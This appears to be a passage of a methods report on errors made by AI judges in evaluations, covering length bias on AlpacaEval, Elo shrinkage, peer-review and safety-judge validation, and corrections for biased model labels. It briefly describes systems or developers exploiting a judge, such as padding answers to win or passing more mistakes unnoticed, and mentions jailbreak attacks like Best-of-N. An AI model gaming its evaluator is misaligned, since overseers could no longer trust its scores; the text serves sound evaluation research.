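*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) mixes a fixed set of human-labelled examples, called anchors, into the stream of new outputs from a product under continuous evaluation. Because the anchors never change, any shift in the judge's scores on them relative to the human labels must come from a change in the judge. The method correctly attributed a real version change to the judge in all 60 test runs. It uses a statistical test designed for repeated checking. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new observation, but this raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

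Anchors can't detect a system that has learned to exploit the judge. The judge may score the anchors exactly as before while passing far more of the system's new mistakes, and only human labels on the new outputs can show this.

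## Judge errors in real evaluation pipelines

Published results often take forms other than a simple pass rate. Leaderboards report ratings, safety tests report how often attacks succeed, and social scientists report differences between groups of texts. Judge errors affect each kind differently, and some of these results are much easier to correct than others.

### Leaderboards based on AI preferences

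AlpacaEval, a widely used chatbot leaderboard, gives each model 805 instructions and compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people in their data also liked longer answers.

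Developers could exploit this, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed. When they told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they told it to be concise, it won 22.9%. They then fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

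The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term represents quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers, but levels off when the difference is large. The researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. For example, if extra length adds 0.6 to an otherwise even comparison, the longer answer has a 65% chance of being preferred, and the adjustment returns it to 50%.

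The table shows win rates in per cent under three instructions about length:

| Instruction | GPT-4 Turbo (baseline), raw | GPT-4 Turbo (baseline), adjusted | GPT-4 (June 2023), raw | GPT-4 (June 2023), adjusted | Claude 2.1, raw | Claude 2.1, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9 | 41.9 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Standard | 50.0 | 50.0 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| Detailed | 64.3 | 51.6 | 23.2 | 33.8 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

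The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's length-adjusted win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. The adjustment also removes the benefit of length even where readers would want a longer answer. It corrects only for length, so a preference for markdown would remain, and it uses no human labels, so it doesn't measure the judge's error rates.

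Current leaderboards use judges on much longer tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models with web access and a command line do work from 44 occupations, and judges compare the results without knowing which model produced them. These comparisons determine each model's Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges on 220 tasks and sets one model's rating at 1600 to fix the scale. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the panel of three replaced a single judge in June 2026.

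On the usual Elo scale, a model that wins 75% of the time is 191 points ahead. If the judge picks the wrong winner in 20% of comparisons, the observed win rate is 65% and the gap shrinks to 108 points. At this error rate, the stronger model's observed win rate can't exceed 80%, which corresponds to 241 points. In practice, judges make fewer errors when the two models are very unequal, so the gaps between closely matched models shrink most. Fixing one model's rating keeps the scale from drifting but doesn't undo this shrinkage.

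Blind comparisons and a varied panel guard against judge errors but don't correct for them, because neither measures how often the panel disagrees with people. For GDPval, the OpenAI dataset behind the benchmark, labindex reports that an experimental automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Artificial Analysis uses its panel rather than that grader, but the disagreement among experts suggests that any judge of this work would be hard to validate.

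In AA-Briefcase, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, judges check the work on each task against a pass-or-fail rubric, then compare two models' work separately on analysis and presentation. Separate verdicts make explicit how much weight presentation gets, but a polished layout may still influence a judge's verdict on the analysis.

### A benchmark with a published grader validation

Free-text benchmarks can publish their judge's errors alongside the scores. Kim, Yoon and colleagues did this for PeerReview Bench in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). In this benchmark, AI reviewers write up to five criticisms of a scientific manuscript. An AI judge, which can open the manuscript's figures and code, decides whether each criticism is correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. An AI reviewer's precision is the share of its criticisms that meet all three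 criteria, averaged over 78 manuscripts.

To validate the judge, the researchers used 908 criticisms from human and AI reviews that two scientists had rated independently. Three candidate judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) agreed with the first scientist about as often as the second scientist did. The judges' agreement was 82% to 88% on correctness, compared with 86% for the second scientist, and 54% to 57% on significance, compared with 60%.

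Both scientists accepted 743 criticisms as correct, and GPT-5.4 rejected 41 of them, so e1 was 5.5%. Both scientists rejected 36 others, and GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of those, so e0 was 36%. Like the lenient judge, GPT-5.4 agreed with the scientists on most of these items (93%) even though it accepted more than a third of the wrong criticisms. It tended to reject valid criticisms that the paper partly addressed and to accept wrong ones that used precise technical language.

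Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 was stricter with human criticisms and more lenient with AI ones. The evidence for strictness is weak. People wrote 71% of the criticisms it wrongly rejected (29 of 41) and 63% of the whole set, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI reviewers wrote 77% of the criticisms it wrongly accepted (10 of 13) and 37% of the set. This larger difference is harder to attribute to chance, but part of it could arise if a larger share of the AI criticisms were wrong.

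Scientists had also rated reviews by three of the AI reviewers on the same criteria, which allows a rough check of the benchmark's headline numbers:

| AI reviewer | Criticisms meeting all three criteria, rated by scientists | Precision, rated by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark leaves out four of the 82 papers that the scientists covered, but omitting them could raise an average by only about 3 points. The two columns may also cover different reviews by the same models. Still, a judge with the same error rates on every reviewer would shrink the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and the gap instead grew from about 10 points to 36. Unless the reviews differed a great deal between the columns, the judge's errors depended on which reviewer wrote the criticism.

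This was hard to foresee from the validation. When the two scientists agreed on a criticism's significance, GPT-5.4 underrated it more often than it overrated it, which would lower precision. But the scientists disagreed about the significance of 298 of the 908 items, and the benchmark has to grade such items too. A judge that accepted most of them would raise precision a lot.

The published precision is the raw share of criticisms that the judge accepts. Correcting it would require the judge's error rates on the combined label, measured separately on each AI reviewer's criticisms. Error rates for correctness alone aren't enough, because a criticism can fail on any of the three criteria.

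### Safety tests that count rare outputs

Safety tests often count harmful outputs, so here a label of 1 means harmful, e1 is the rate of misses and e0 the rate of false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are harmful and that the judge misses 10% of those and flags 2% of the harmless ones. The expected raw rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.009 + 0.0198 = 0.0288

or 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. False alarms make up 0.0198/0.0288 = 69% of the flags, even though the judge is right about 98% of all outputs. If a second model produced harmful outputs twice as often, its raw rate would be 3.8%, so a doubling of the harm would look like a rise of less than a third.

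With exact error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the truth: (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.01. But the evaluator has to measure the false-alarm rate, and with 200 harmless calibration items its standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) = 0.0099

or about 1 percentage point, which is as large as the harmful rate itself. On average the judge flags four of the 200. If it happens to flag two, the corrected rate is 2.1%, and if it flags six, the corrected rate is −0.1%. Narrowing the 95% interval to half a point either way would take about 3,800 harmless items. The miss rate matters much less, because it applies to only 1% of outputs.

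Having people check the flagged outputs is usually better. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge would flag about 288, and people would confirm 90 of them as harmful. Checking these 288 outputs removes every false alarm and shows that at least 0.9% of all outputs are harmful. Dividing by 1 − e1 corrects for the harmful outputs the judge missed and gives 1.0%. If the miss rate were 20% instead of 10%, the estimate would rise only to 1.1%. A random sample of 288 outputs would contain about three harmful ones, too few for a useful estimate.

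The remaining risk is that the judge misses far more than the evaluator thinks. Having people check a random sample of unflagged outputs limits this risk without assuming a miss rate. If they read 1,000 and find none harmful, the harmful rate among unflagged outputs is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so at most about 1.2% of the 10,000 outputs are harmful.

A recent study measured similar errors in real safety judges. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated evaluators to the same responses from two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The responses came from attacks that add a computer-generated string of text to a harmful request. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 responses and found 48 harmful, or 4.6%. The following error rates come from their counts for four of the evaluators:

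| Evaluator | Missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Raw rate | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 7 (15%) | 27 (2.7%) | 6.5% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 (6%) | 20 (2.0%) | 6.3% | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 (44%) | 6 (0.6%) | 3.2% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 (73%) | 45 (4.5%) | 5.6% | 78% |

OpenAI Moderation found only 13 of the 48 harmful responses, but its raw rate was the closest of the four to the human rate because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

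The choice of evaluator also affected which model looked safer. By the human labels, attacks succeeded on 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

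Differential error explains both results. HarmBench missed five of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses but 16 of Llama 3's 26, mostly answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 11 responses from Llama 2 and 34 from Llama 3. Nearly all of the 34 were refusals, often mentioning the bomb or weapon in the request. Correcting both models' scores with HarmBench's pooled error rates would widen its false gap from 2.5 to 4.5 points. Shared calibration failed in the same way in the MMLU-Pro study.

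Not all of these disagreements are mistakes. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, so it wasn't designed to catch fake news. The labelling rule counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm, but counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if they wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The measured rate also depends on the cut-off. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

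False alarms are more damaging when an attacker can try many times. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response as harmful. If false alarms were independent and occurred 2% of the time, the attack would appear to succeed against a model that never produced anything harmful on 64% of requests after 50 tries and on 87% after 100.

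*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' false alarms distort comparisons of real attacks. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

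Multiplying by this share removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful responses that the judge missed. The study couldn't measure misses, because people labelled only flagged responses. It also found that four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. One judge had already flagged every response in that subset, so it contained few of the obvious refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The result therefore shows only that the judges struggle with difficult cases.

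### Comparing human and AI peer reviews

Kim and colleagues also used an AI judge, this time with a correction, to measure how often two reviewers of the same paper raise the same criticism. Forty-five scientists had spent 469 hours rating individual criticisms, but pairing every criticism with every other one from the same paper produced 65,704 pairs, too many to label by hand. GPT-5.4 labelled the pairs, giving a 1 when both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper.

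On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 matches and 91 of 94 non-matches. Its miss rate was therefore 12.9%, its false-match rate 3.2% and its J 0.84. The researchers applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, and their intervals account for both the calibration errors and the differences between papers:

| Reviewers compared | Raw match rate | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
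| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction barely changed the rate for AI models because that rate is close to 20%, where false positives and false negatives roughly cancel at these error rates. It nearly halved the rate for humans. After the correction, AI reviewers appear to repeat each other about six times as often as humans do, up from about three and a half times before it.

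That factor of six depends on just three mistakes among 94 pairs. If GPT-5.4 had made only one, the corrected rate for human reviewers would be 5.7%, and if it had made five, the rate would be 0.8%. The published interval reflects this uncertainty, and at its upper end the factor would be less than three.

The correction also assumes that the error rates carry over to pairs of human criticisms, none of which were in the calibration set. Kim and colleagues call this plausible but untested. The rates may not carry over, because two criticisms are easier to confuse when they concern the same part of the paper. This was true of 27 of the 94 non-matching calibration pairs (29%), but only about 9% of non-matching human pairs. If all three false matches in the calibration set occurred on such pairs, the false-match rate for human reviewers would be about 1%, their corrected match rate would be 5.8%,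 and the factor would again be about three and a half. In either case, AI reviewers overlap more than human reviewers, but how much more is uncertain.

Another headline result, Kim and colleagues' finding that 26% of AI criticisms had no human counterpart, is less secure. To find a counterpart, the judge compares each AI criticism with about 23 human ones. If its false-match rate is 3.2% per pair and its errors are independent, it would find a false match for about half of the AI criticisms that no human had made. The 164 pairs measure only the error rate per pair. Directly measuring how often the judge is wrong about a whole criticism would require a sample of AI criticisms that people had checked against all the human ones.

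Corrected estimates can be imprecise. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes an internal analysis in which a model classified about 4,000 records to estimate how many poor job recommendations could be fixed with information the system could already represent. People checked about 100 records and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. Correcting for these error rates raised the estimate from 56.4% to 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If the 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given an unbiased estimate with an interval about half as wide.

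### False conclusions in social science

Social scientists use language models to label texts by topic, sentiment or political position, then test whether the labels differ between groups. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and several prompts per task. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

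The smallest models led to wrong conclusions about 50% of the time and the best about 31%. The 31% is the simple average of GPT-4o's error rates on hypotheses with and without a true effect. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases, although a valid test should do so only about 5% of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%, for a total error rate of 36%.

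Shrinkage explains many of the missed effects, but false discoveries usually come from an error rate that differs between groups. Suppose 30% of the texts in each of two groups express a certain opinion, and the model misses 10% of these in both. If its false-positive rate is 30% in one group and 35% in the other, it will report rates of 48.0% and 51.5%. A larger dataset makes this false difference more convincing, because it would usually not be statistically significant with 500 texts per group but would usually be highly significant with 5,000.

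In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), signs of prestige shifted a model's annotations by 12 to 13 points. A researcher using those annotations to compare prestigious firms with others would partly measure the model's bias. The bias also varies between models, and Kotte warns that switching models partway through a project can reverse a finding even if the analysis stays the same.

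High accuracy only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, using a model with an F1 score of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. Even when an analysis based on model output correctly detected an effect and its direction, the estimated size was off by 41% to 77% on average. Conclusions were least reliable when results were near the usual significance threshold.

Some of the 31% reflects how Baumann and colleagues define a wrong conclusion. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the model counts as wrong, even though the two results are nearly the same. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and error rates fell as models improved, so current models may do better. But the false-positive rate barely fell between small and large models, and it was 26% for both the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

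The researchers also tested how easily someone could cheat by picking the model and prompt that gave the result they wanted. For 94% of hypotheses without a true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. With around a hundred combinations, chance alone would produce many of these, so the figure doesn't show what usually happens to an honest researcher. It is still a good reason for researchers to choose the model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they tried.

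Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced the false-positive rate to about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30% and 38%. Two corrections related to PPI lowered it again, in one case to the nominal 5%, but they also increased the share of true effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. This increase partly overstates the loss, because the uncorrected analyses detected some effects only through intervals that were too narrow.

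With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions overall, about 20%. In large samples, a well-tuned correction shouldn't do worse than using its human labels alone. It probably did worse here because the 1,000 labels had to cover both groups and also be used to tune the correction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages, ppi_py and dsl, that use human labels to correct regressions based on model labels.

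### A reporting checklist

A report based on an AI judge should include:

- The definition of a 1, any cut-off used to reach it, and who supplied the human labels. In the safety study, changing one cut-off moved the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.
- The judge's version, its full prompt and what it could see, along with every other model and prompt that the evaluator tried.
- The four calibration counts (correct passes, missed passes, false passes and correct fails), for the same label that the headline number uses. PeerReview Bench needed these for its combined label as well as for correctness.
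- How the evaluator chose the calibration items, and any group in the test set that they leave out, such as the pairs of human criticisms in the peer-review study.
- Error rates for each system or group, if the report compares them.
- The raw score, the corrected score before clipping, and an interval that includes the calibration error. If the human labels come from a random sample of the test set, the report should also give the estimate from those labels alone.
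- For rare outcomes, the number of flags that people checked and confirmed, and the number of unflagged outputs they read.
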